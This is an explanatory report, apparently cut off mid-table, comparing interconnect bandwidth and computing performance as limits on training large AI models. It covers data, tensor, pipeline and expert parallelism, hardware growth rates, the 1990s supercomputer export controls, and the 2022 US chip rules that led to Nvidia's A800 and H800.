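# Interconnect Bandwidth versus Computing Performance in Training Large AI Models

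## How many chips train one model together

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that calculate and exchange data at the same time. Training time depends mainly on the chips' computing performance and interconnect bandwidth. Computing performance, sometimes called raw compute, is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips per second. Chips with low computing performance take longer to do the arithmetic, and chips with low interconnect bandwidth sit idle while they wait for data, so engineers have to balance the two. Since 2022, the United States has also used these measures, in changing combinations, to decide which AI chips China may buy.

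### Why one chip is not enough

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the chips first run a batch of tokens through the model (the forward pass). They then work backwards from the errors to calculate the gradients, which show how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Finally, a procedure called the optimiser updates the parameters, which requires storing a few extra numbers for each one.

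The chips that train a model must have enough memory for its parameters, the running averages kept by the optimiser, and the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, counts ten bytes per parameter with the common optimiser Adam: two for the parameter and eight for Adam's running averages. At that rate, the parameters and averages of Beam, a model with 501.3 billion parameters that the company Reflection AI described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), fill 5 terabytes (TB). The Nvidia chips used to train Beam have 288 gigabytes (GB) each, so holding the parameters and averages takes at least 18 chips. Activations need additional memory, and can be far larger. For Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model, the textbook gives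 130 GB for the parameters and averages and 42 TB for the activations of a 16-million-token batch.

The memory needed for training sets the minimum number of chips. Developers use hundreds of times that number because a single chip would take decades to do the arithmetic.

### The measures of a current chip

Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia's B300 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 as the GB300 NVL72. A chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads from or writes to its own memory, is separate from its interconnect bandwidth. Interconnects come in two tiers. A scale-up link, such as Nvidia's NVLink, is the fast connection among the chips in one server or rack. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, is slower and connects the servers or racks across a whole data centre. *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025), from the chip designers' conference Hot Chips, uses the same two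 terms.

Makers usually quote the scale-up link's bandwidth in bytes, adding both directions, and the network's in bits, counting only one, so the quoted figures aren't directly comparable. According to the hardware appendix of *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the 900 GB/s of NVLink on the H100, an older Nvidia chip, is the sum of both directions, while its 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapter carries 50 GB/s each way. The table below gives the bandwidth of both kinds of link in terabytes per second, in one direction. The middle column divides the B300's computing performance by each bandwidth.

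| Per chip | B300 | Operations the B300 can do per byte moved | Rubin, its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance, 16-bit | 2,250 TFLOP/s | | 4,000 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | about 280 | 19.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up link, one direction | 0.9 TB/s | 2,500 | 1.5 TB/s |
| Scale-out network, one direction | 0.1 TB/s | 22,500 | 0.225 TB/s |

One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and "16-bit" is the length of the numbers used in the calculation. The 2,250 is the peak for the version of the chip that Reflection used. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the B300 at 2,500 and also gives its memory bandwidth. The link speeds come from Nvidia's 2026 account of training on GB300 racks, and the Rubin column comes from Nvidia's specifications. Rubin's ratio of 16-bit computing speed to bandwidth is roughly the same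 as the B300's. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin reaches 17,500 TFLOP/s with the same links, so developers who train with shorter numbers need much more bandwidth to keep the chip fully used, unless they also shorten the numbers they send.

A training run keeps a B300 busy only if the chip does at least 2,500 operations for every byte it sends over NVLink and at least 22,500 for every byte it sends over the network. Reflection's racks had half the network speed shown in the table, which doubles the network requirement to 45,000 operations per byte.

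The chip model does not determine how many chips share the fast interconnect. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also used B300s, but in servers of eight, so any group of more than eight chips had to use the network. The paper warns that its measurements are not directly comparable with those from 72-chip racks, and that rated bandwidth is an upper limit rather than what a training run achieves.

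### How much arithmetic a run takes

Training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run, follows a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four because it does that work twice, once to find the parameter's gradient and once to carry the error back to the previous layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the same split. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) for the convention, and counts only active parameters. Counting only active parameters matters for Beam because it is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token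 passes through only a few of them. Of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion are active for any one token.

Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens). A single B300 running continuously at its peak speed would need 47 years to do them.

No chip runs at its peak for a whole training run. Utilisation is the share of peak computing performance that goes into useful arithmetic, and Beam's averaged 18 percent. At that rate, each chip does about 405 trillion useful operations per second, and the run takes 95,500 chip-days, or 15.5 days on the 6,144 chips that Reflection used. The real run lasted 21.9 days, and 16.9 of those days (77 percent) went into steps that the final model kept. The rule's estimate is about 8 percent below that 16.9-day figure. Most of the remaining five days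 went to failures, from which the run recovered 103 times, and to 1.7 days when the cluster did other work.

The rule is about as accurate for a model without experts. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, for which the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations; the team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model trains on text it generates, needs a different count because generating the text also takes arithmetic. For Beam, between four and five chips generated text for every chip that trained on it.

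Eighteen percent is low compared with the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which names memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead as the usual causes of loss. The links don't account for the whole shortfall. Even on plain matrix multiplication, H100s and B200s usually reach only 80 to 85 percent of their stated peak, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Software also accounts for a lot. Nvidia reports that better software alone made the same GB300 racks 1.5 times faster at training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, within six months. Reflection found one routine that occupied so much of each chip that the communication routines could not start. Replacing it cut the time of a step by 10 percent without making the links any faster, though anyone measuring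 waiting time would have attributed the delay to the links.

### Four ways to divide the work

Large training runs combine several methods of splitting a model and its data across chips. These methods differ greatly in how much interconnect bandwidth they need.

| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch of tokens | gradients | once per step | scale-out network |
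| Tensor parallelism | the matrices inside each layer | activations | in every layer, forward and backward | scale-up link |
| Pipeline parallelism | the sequence of layers | activations at the border between two groups of layers | once per border for each small batch, forward and backward | either |
| Expert parallelism | the experts | tokens on their way to an expert and back | in every expert layer, forward and backward | scale-up link where possible |

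In data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the model and works on its own tokens. In each step, the chips average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. A chip can send one layer's gradients while it calculates those of the layer before, and this overlap hides much of the communication time.

Whether overlap can hide all of it is a matter of arithmetic. For a layer with P parameters, the backward pass takes 4 × P operations per token, and averaging the gradients takes about 4 × P bytes of traffic per chip, however many tokens the chip has processed. P cancels out. The arithmetic takes longer than the traffic whenever

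tokens per chip > computing performance ÷ bandwidth

The right-hand side is in the middle column of the first table. It is 22,500 tokens per chip per step if B300s average their gradients directly over the network. In practice, the chips in a rack first add up their gradients over the fast link, and each then sends only its share of the sum to other racks. The threshold of 22,500 then applies to the whole rack, which is a little over 300 tokens per chip and easy to meet. The threshold is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because the chips must average the gradients of all the experts although each token uses only a few of them. Beam has 21 times as many total parameters as active ones, so its threshold is 21 times higher.

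Plain data parallelism doesn't save memory, since each chip must still hold the whole model. Developers therefore use a variant, fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest as it needs them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, Nvidia, 2026) puts the resulting traffic at 1.5 times that of ordinary gradient averaging, and it recurs for every small batch within a step instead of once at the end. However, a chip can start fetching parameters well ahead of time, because the fetch doesn't depend on any earlier result.

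In tensor parallelism, each chip computes a slice of every layer, and the next layer cannot begin until the chips have combined their partial results. The textbook's formula divides the layer's width by the ratio of computing performance to bandwidth to give the number of chips that can share a layer before communication takes longer than computation. Llama 3 70B has layers about 30,000 numbers wide. About a dozen B300s can share one over NVLink, where the ratio is 2,500 operations per byte. Only one or two can share one over the network, where the ratio is 22,500, so tensor parallelism across racks is impractical.

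Pipeline parallelism puts the least load on the links between chips. Each group of chips, or stage, holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. Very little data moves between stages, and How To Scale Your Model recommends the method for large models on low-bandwidth links. However, the chips sit idle for part of the time. With four stages and a single batch, each stage works a quarter of the time. Splitting the batch into 12 small ones and sending them through one after another reduces the idle share to 3 parts in 15, or 20 percent, and better schedules reduce it further.

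Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. In every expert layer, each chip must send its tokens to the chips that hold their experts and get the results back before it can continue. Nvidia, which sells racks that solve this problem, says throughput in such models depends on communication as much as on computing performance. The reasoning is sound, because experts reduce the arithmetic per token and so leave the chips less calculation to do while data is in transit. Fan and colleagues point out that each token goes to a fixed number of experts at most, so the data each chip sends stops growing as the group gets larger, whereas in tensor parallelism it grows with every chip added. Expert groups can therefore be much larger than tensor-parallel groups. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept both its expert groups and the splitting of its attention layers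 (the layers that relate tokens to one another) inside the rack.

### The time of one step

Two quantities govern how long a step takes:

arithmetic time = operations per chip ÷ computing performance

communication time = bytes per chip ÷ bandwidth

If the chips never compute and communicate at the same time, a training step takes the sum of the computation time and the communication time. If the two overlap perfectly, the step takes only as long as the longer one. Real steps fall between these bounds, apart from overheads that neither time includes. The bounds differ by at most a factor of two, because the sum can't exceed twice the longer time. *How To Scale Your Model* calls a run compute-bound when computation takes longer and communication-bound when communication does.

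Suppose a training step needs 10 seconds of arithmetic and 4 seconds of communication. The step lasts 10 seconds if the two overlap perfectly and 14 if they don't overlap. Halving the speed of the links raises communication to 8 seconds, so the step lasts between 10 and 18 seconds, and with perfect overlap the slower links don't lengthen it. Halving the computing performance instead makes the step last between 20 and 24 seconds. If communication takes 20 seconds and arithmetic 10, the step initially lasts between 20 and 30 seconds. Halving the speed of the links then lengthens it to between 40 and 50 seconds, while halving the computing performance leaves it at 20 with perfect overlap and raises it to 40 with none. The same cut can therefore leave the step time unchanged or double it, depending on which of the two took longer to begin with and how much the developer manages to overlap them.

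A buyer who can only get weaker chips has an obvious remedy, which is to buy more of them. Whether it works depends on the links. The textbook's example is Llama 3 70B on TPU v5p chips, made by Google, with a batch of 16 million tokens. Under fully sharded data parallelism these chips need about 850 tokens each per step to stay compute-bound, so at most some 18,800 of them can share the batch, and at 50 percent utilisation they finish in 17 days. Varying the chip in that example shows what each kind of cut does:

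| Chip | Tokens needed per chip | Most chips that can share the batch | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 850 | 18,800 | 17 |
| Half the computing performance, full links | 425 | 37,600 | 17 |
| Full computing performance, half the link speed | 1,700 | 9,400 | 34 |
| Half of both | 850 | 18,800 | 34 |

If chips run at half speed but have full-speed links, a buyer can make up the whole loss by buying twice as many. Total traffic doubles because twice as many chips exchange the same gradients, but the number of links doubles too. Buying more chips doesn't make up for half-speed links, because it shortens the arithmetic but not each chip's communication time. Beyond 9,400 chips, the buyer pays for hardware that sits idle during communication. Slow links therefore limit how many chips can usefully work on one run, but they barely slow a run that needs fewer chips than that limit.

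Developers can raise that ceiling by adding tensor parallelism, which lowers the requirement on the TPU v5p from 850 tokens per chip to about 100. But the requirement then depends on the square of the ratio of computing performance to bandwidth, so halving the link speed quadruples it. Larger batches would also help, but past a certain size each additional token improves the gradient very little, and training can become unstable.

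With fast links, more than 12,000 chips can train one model together efficiently. Fan and colleagues went from 4,096 to 12,288 GB300 chips on a model with two trillion parameters and kept 98 percent of the throughput per chip. They tested weak scaling, in which the total work grows with the number of chips. A buyer of weaker chips has a harder task, because they have to split a fixed batch among more chips.

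### Three questions that the debate runs together

For a given model on given hardware, comparing the time spent on arithmetic with the time spent on communication shows which of the two limits a training run. The answer can change when the developer adds chips or rewrites the software.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth took about 3.3 years or more to double. Arithmetic may therefore have driven progress over the decades, and bandwidth may now be the scarce resource because it grew more slowly. These historical rates don't show which term is larger in a particular run.

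The effect of an export control depends more on what buyers can substitute for the restricted resource, and at what price, than on which resource is scarce. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep training frontier models despite the controls, but at a much higher cost, and raising that cost is a more realistic measure of a control's success than stopping training altogether. If developers find ways to train that send far less data, a limit on the links between chips can fail even where those links are the bottleneck. A limit on computing performance can still be effective when training runs are short of bandwidth, provided buyers cannot get enough of the weaker chips to make up the difference.

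## What the history of computer hardware shows

One argument for limiting computing performance rather than links comes from the history of the hardware. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI results improved as developers used more training compute.
- Training compute rose because chips became faster and developers used more of them.
- Link speeds rose much more slowly than computing performance.
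- Therefore computing performance drove AI progress, and limiting it slows training more than limiting links does.

The data at least roughly support each premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because using more chips in one training run depends on the links between them.

### Who makes the argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, makes the best-known case for compute. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation won by a large margin because computation kept getting cheaper. Researchers who built their own knowledge of a problem into a program gained in the short run, but much more computation soon became available, and methods that could use it overtook theirs.

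The chip study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, who studies computing power at MIT, names better hardware as a key factor in the AI boom, alongside better algorithms and larger datasets. Policy writers in Washington now say much the same. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that US chip controls are really about AI, because advanced AI needs so much computing power. David Feith says in a statement on the website of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale.

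These claims are about the total amount of computation. Sutton's reason, falling cost, applies equally to one very fast chip and to thousands of cheap ones. But thousands of chips can train a single model only if they exchange data quickly enough. CSIS illustrates the scale of computing that AI needs by counting chips, about 25,000 of them to train GPT-4.

### How fast chips, memory and links improved

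Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, from the first models of the mid-2000s to the B300 of 2025. They used the theoretical peak speeds in Nvidia's documents because no single test program has been run on every chip. They fitted an exponential curve to each measure, which gives a constant yearly growth rate. They repeated this for the top chip of each year, the one with the highest average peak performance in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic among chips with a known launch price.

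For those top chips, 16-bit performance grew by 68.7 percent a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6 percent. The number of operations a chip could do per byte of memory traffic therefore doubled every 2.6 years. Launch prices rose by 22.7 percent a year, so a dollar bought only about 37 percent more 16-bit performance each year.

Two design changes account for much of the growth in 16-bit performance. Nvidia first added 16-bit hardware to its chips in 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for earlier years. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. Together, these changes raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Nvidia can't make either change twice, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the same rate. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 62 percent a year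 for all 102 chips, while the research group Epoch AI, which covered more makers and treated Tensor Cores separately, had found 36 percent.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares growth rates for server hardware over about 20 years. Every two years, peak computing performance grew 3.0 times, memory bandwidth 1.6 times and interconnect bandwidth 1.4 times. Over the whole period, they grew by factors of roughly 60,000, 100 and 30 respectively. For every byte it can send over a link, a chip can now do about 2,000 times as many operations as at the start.

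*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. In *It's Time for Low Latency*, Rumble, Ongaro and colleagues report that ordinary network bandwidth grew more than 3,000-fold in 30 years. The table converts all these figures to yearly rates and adds one from Blablová and Rahman.

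| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance, Nvidia's top chips | 2007–2025 | 69% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Peak performance, server hardware | about 20 years | 73% | Gholami and colleagues |
| 64-bit performance, Nvidia chips | 2012–2022 | 55% | *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* |
| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia's top chips | 2007–2025 | 30% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
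| Memory bandwidth, server hardware | about 20 years | 26% | Gholami and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia chips | 2012–2022 | 33% | *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* |
| Memory bandwidth, non-Chinese AI chips | 2017–2025 | 13% | Blablová and Rahman |
| Bandwidth of ordinary networks | 30 years | 31% | Rumble and colleagues |
| Interconnect bandwidth, server hardware | about 20 years | 18% | Gholami and colleagues |

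Computing performance grew faster than bandwidth in every comparison, though the size of the gap depends on the link. The bandwidth of ordinary networks grew about as quickly as that of chip memory. Network latency, the delay before a message arrives, fell only about 30-fold in 30 years, or 11 percent a year. Latency matters most when chips exchange many small messages and must wait for each one.

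The long-term trend also describes the last few years poorly. From the H100 (2022) to the B300 (2025), NVLink bandwidth doubled, while 16-bit performance per chip grew about 2.3-fold, from roughly 990 to 2,250 TFLOP/s. With Rubin, network bandwidth per chip grows more than 16-bit performance. Two generations are too few to establish a new trend, but the bandwidth of Nvidia's links is evidently no longer falling behind computing performance as fast as it used to.

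### Faster chips, or more of them

Training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that to higher spending rather than better hardware. In a separate analysis of the models with the most training compute since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
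| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Computing performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The three factors multiply, so Epoch AI calculated the shares from their logarithms. Over six years at these rates, faster chips alone would raise training compute about 8-fold, longer runs 13-fold and additional chips 23-fold. The split is fairly stable, though not exact. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in performance per chip to 1.6-fold a year, and looking only at the top five models raises additional chips' share to 48 percent.

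Faster chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth attributed to computing performance in the historical argument. The largest part came from training each model on more chips. Google used 800 chips for one model in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*).

Because slow links limit how many chips can usefully work on one run, the 40 percent that came from larger numbers of chips depended on networks that could connect so many. *China Chips and Moore's Law*, an article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, connects the importance of link speed to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's view that Moore's Law is dead. The number of transistors on a chip used to double every two years and now doubles about every three. Buyers who want computing power to keep growing at the old pace have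 to join more chips together.

Crediting the whole 40 percent to links would be just as wrong. A developer also needs money, electricity and chips, and if money was the scarcest of these, the network only had to be good enough. Epoch AI's figures can't show whether links ever held growth back, but its account of the longer trend offers one hint that they did. Epoch AI suggests there that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10²² operations because developers then needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. It isn't confident in that explanation, and large clusters are hard to build for many reasons besides their links.

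Total link capacity has also grown faster than the speed of each link, because every additional chip comes with its own links. If the number of chips grows 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each link 1.18-fold, the combined bandwidth of all the links in a leading cluster doubles every year, while combined computing performance grows 2.4-fold. This is a rough estimate, since the two rates come from different hardware. Combined bandwidth doesn't determine how long a training step takes, because each chip still has to send its own data over its own link, but its growth shows that developers expanded links and arithmetic at similar rates.

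The number of chips will probably matter more in the future. Epoch AI estimates that training runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers who want to maintain the growth in training compute will need even more chips, possibly spread over several clusters. Recent sales support this expectation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing performance doubled. By the same logarithmic method, about 70 percent of the increase in performance came from shipping more chips. Customers also use these chips to run finished models, so not all of the increase went into training.

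### Why the slowest-growing part can set the pace

Computer scientists have worried about a gap between arithmetic and data movement since at least 1990. Gholami and colleagues trace the term "memory wall" to a 1995 paper by William Wulf and Sally McKee. In the paper's example, a processor has 80 percent of its data nearby and must fetch the rest from main memory. If each fetch takes five cycles, fetching takes an average of one cycle per operation (0.2 × 5). If fetches take longer than five cycles, memory limits the program's speed, and a faster processor makes no difference.

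The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. For example, a training step might need 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication. The hardware then improves at the rates Gholami and colleagues found, while the work and the number of chips stay the same.

| Years later | Arithmetic | Communication | Step, with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 s | 1 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 3.3 s | 0.71 s | 3.3 s |
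| 4 | 1.1 s | 0.51 s | 1.1 s |
| 6 | 0.37 s | 0.36 s | 0.37 s |
| 8 | 0.12 s | 0.26 s | 0.26 s |

For six years, the training step speeds up exactly as much as the chips do, 27-fold, and interconnect bandwidth appears not to matter. Over the next two years, the chips triple in speed again, but the step gets only 30 percent shorter because communication now takes longer than arithmetic. An observer in year six could correctly conclude from the record that computing performance had driven progress so far, but would be wrong to expect the same over the next two years.

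In practice, developers change the work, and they can postpone the crossover by giving each chip more tokens per step or widening the model's layers. But larger models required more communication, because developers had to split them across chips. Gholami and colleagues calculate that the largest language models of 2018 to 2022 grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single chip doubled.

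Direct evidence that links became the bottleneck is more limited than the trend lines suggest. Gholami and colleagues measured the effect of memory rather than links, and they ran already trained models on one Intel processor rather than training them. GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base for about the same number of operations because it had to read far more data from memory. Their argument about links rests on the growth rates. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for AI hardware, also states that the bandwidth and delay of links become dominant as models run across many chips.

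Supercomputer designers reached a similar conclusion from the physics. In *A Network Architecture for Petaflops Supercomputers*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, DeBenedictis studied what it would take to build a machine capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about half the peak of a single B300. To gain the full benefit of faster processors, designers would have to raise bandwidth in proportion and cut the time a message takes to cross the machine to 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so the size of the machine limits how much engineers can reduce the delay, even though they can raise bandwidth by adding links.

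Bandwidth may also have grown slowly because buyers did not want more of it. Prices help to distinguish between the two explanations, at least for memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* reports that the cost per unit of bandwidth in high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, which it attributes to manufacturing difficulties. Buyers paid the higher price even as arithmetic got cheaper, which suggests that they were short of memory bandwidth. A comparable price series for links would be more useful here than any of the growth rates.

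A bottleneck doesn't stop progress if developers can use more of a plentiful resource to save a scarce one. In one common technique, the chip discards most of the activations from the forward pass and recalculates them when it needs them. Gholami and colleagues report that this reduces the memory needed for activations by up to a factor of five while adding 20 percent more arithmetic. Whenever such a trade is available, faster arithmetic still speeds up training on hardware that is short of another resource.

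### Better algorithms

Another objection is that chips and links both explain less of AI progress than the argument implies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI developers increasingly make progress through more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper ways of running models, not only through raw computing power. If so, any limit on hardware has less effect than one would expect from the growth in training compute.

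According to Epoch AI's figures, training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. To match that growth, better algorithms would have had to halve the compute needed for a given result every six months. To match the contribution of faster chips alone, they would have had to halve it only every two years. Algorithms could therefore have mattered more than faster chips but less than the total growth in training compute.

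Progress in hardware and progress in algorithms are hard to separate in practice. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in hardware performance. That increase appears in the chip statistics, but it was useful only because researchers found ways to train models with less precise numbers. Sutton argues that the methods that won were the ones that could make use of more computation. A better algorithm of that kind makes additional chips more useful.

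Some algorithms also reduce the load on one part of the hardware by increasing it on another. Microsoft's ZeRO software removes duplicate copies of the optimiser's data and spreads what remains across chips, which let researchers train models eight times larger in the same memory. Fully sharded data parallelism and mixture-of-experts models likewise save memory or arithmetic but depend more on the links between chips.

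### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has previously limited computing performance without directly limiting links. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers, to control exports of the ten or so fastest models, which the two governments listed by name. The list soon became outdated, so in 1991 they replaced it with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The United States raised the threshold to 1,500 Mtops in 1994.

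The unit measured composite theoretical performance, which officials calculated from the time a processor needed for each instruction and the length of the numbers it worked with, much as today's export rules multiply operations per second by bit length. The formula's rule for adding up the processors inside one machine indirectly made some allowance for the links among them, but the formula had no rule for separate computers on a network.

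In *Building on the Basics*, a study written at Stanford University under a Commerce Department contract, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) examined whether such a threshold could still work. They argued that controls made sense only if important military problems required powerful computers, countries of concern could use such computers, and governments could keep track of the machines. They judged the last condition by features such as a computer's size, its price, how many had been sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and how easily the owner could upgrade it.

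The hardest machines to control were workstations in which several processors shared one memory, because a buyer could order a small version below the threshold and later add processor boards without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues estimated that by mid-1995 governments could no longer control anything below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, about three times the official threshold. They expected that level to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. The military applications they wanted to protect began at about 7,000 Mtops, so a threshold could be both enforceable and useful only within a narrow range that would soon disappear.

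Clusters posed a different problem because, according to Goodman and colleagues, most contained no part that a government could easily control. Their owners joined ordinary workstations over Ethernet or another commercial network and used free software from the internet to divide the work. The US control list had a separate entry for equipment that connected computers at very high data rates, but ordinary clusters didn't need it. For a considerable number of applications, a cluster of up to about 16 workstations could match a more integrated machine.

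Goodman and colleagues didn't use clusters to set the level of computing performance that governments could no longer control, because of the links between the machines. The networks in clusters were 10 to 100 times worse in bandwidth and delay than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on weather prediction and other problems in which the processors must constantly exchange results. Two systems with the same Mtops rating could differ greatly in what they could do, and Goodman and colleagues recommended that a future test also count interconnect bandwidth and delay, along with memory and several other features.

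The study also describes how countries under the controls responded. India had bought a Cray supercomputer for its weather service in 1986, on terms that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built their own machines from commercially available processors, and in 1992 introduced the Param 8600, which reached 1.5 billion operations per second with 64 processors. Several Indian and Russian machines used Intel's i860 chip for arithmetic and paired it with the transputer, a slower chip that engineers liked for its built-in communication links. Soviet designers had combined weak processors since the 1960s but produced few machines that their customers could use. By 1995, Western workstations beyond the reach of the controls had overtaken most of these projects. Large configurations also needed specialised software, which Goodman and colleagues thought might be harder to produce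 than the hardware.

They judged that the controls had worked beyond reasonable expectations during the Cold War. Del Sozzo and colleagues are more pessimistic about export controls in general, citing Britain's complete failure to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution. Both views can be right if controls can delay a rival for years but not stop it permanently.

The Stanford study *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the changes to US export controls that President Clinton announced in October 1995. In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly difficult to identify any application that was vital to security, likely to interest a country of concern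 and impossible without a computer that governments could control. Their study helped to shape further changes in 1999. By January 2001 exporters could send machines of up to 28,000 Mtops to the countries that the rules called Tier 3 without an individual licence, and according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, the government then raised the limit again.

A month earlier, Congress's audit office, the GAO, had declared the whole system ineffective. Its report *Export Controls* (2000) objected that the rules applied to individual machines and so couldn't prevent a country from linking many weaker, uncontrolled ones to exceed the threshold. Slow networks still limited what such clusters could do at the time, but commercial networks have improved a great deal since. Companies now train their largest AI models on thousands of separate servers joined by Ethernet or InfiniBand.

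## The A800 and H800: full computing performance with slower links

When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, it considered both their computing performance and their link speed, as Goodman and colleagues had recommended in 1995. But it restricted only chips that were fast in both respects, so a chip with slow links was exempt no matter how fast it computed. A month later Nvidia was offering such a chip in China, the A800, and in March 2023 it announced a faster one, the H800. Both had the same 16-bit computing performance as the chips they replaced, but their links were slower by a third or more. Comparing them with the original chips comes close to an experiment on whether training is slowed more by limits on link speed or on computing performance.

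### Two conditions for a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the rule. The Bureau, which belongs to the Commerce Department, required a licence for exporting a chip to China only if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, adding up both directions and all inputs and outputs except those to working memory.
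- Its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to at least 4,800.

The Bureau later named the second measure total processing performance (TPP). A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 300 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 600 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If it supports several bit lengths, the highest product counts. For most chips that met both conditions, officials would refuse a licence by default.

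The thresholds almost exactly matched the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time. With 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 has a TPP of 4,992, and its NVLink runs at 600 GB/s. The H100, which Nvidia was about to release, far exceeded both thresholds.

The Commerce Department gave its clearest explanation for including links at a public briefing that month. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) said that the restrictions covered only chips with very high performance that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". She said the department had drawn its measures narrowly to target the chips of greatest concern and disrupt commerce as little as possible. On that account, the link condition served to shorten the list of controlled chips. Because a chip had to meet both conditions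 to be controlled, a chipmaker could avoid the controls by reducing link speed instead of performance.

### How Nvidia complied

*Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, Reuters, November 2022) reported that Chinese server makers were already advertising the A800. A distributor's specifications put its chip-to-chip speed at 400 GB/s. Nvidia confirmed the chip and said that production had begun in its third quarter, which ended in October. Nvidia also said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so a software lock would not have been enough.

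| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing performance, TFLOP/s | 312 | 312 | about 990 | about 990 |
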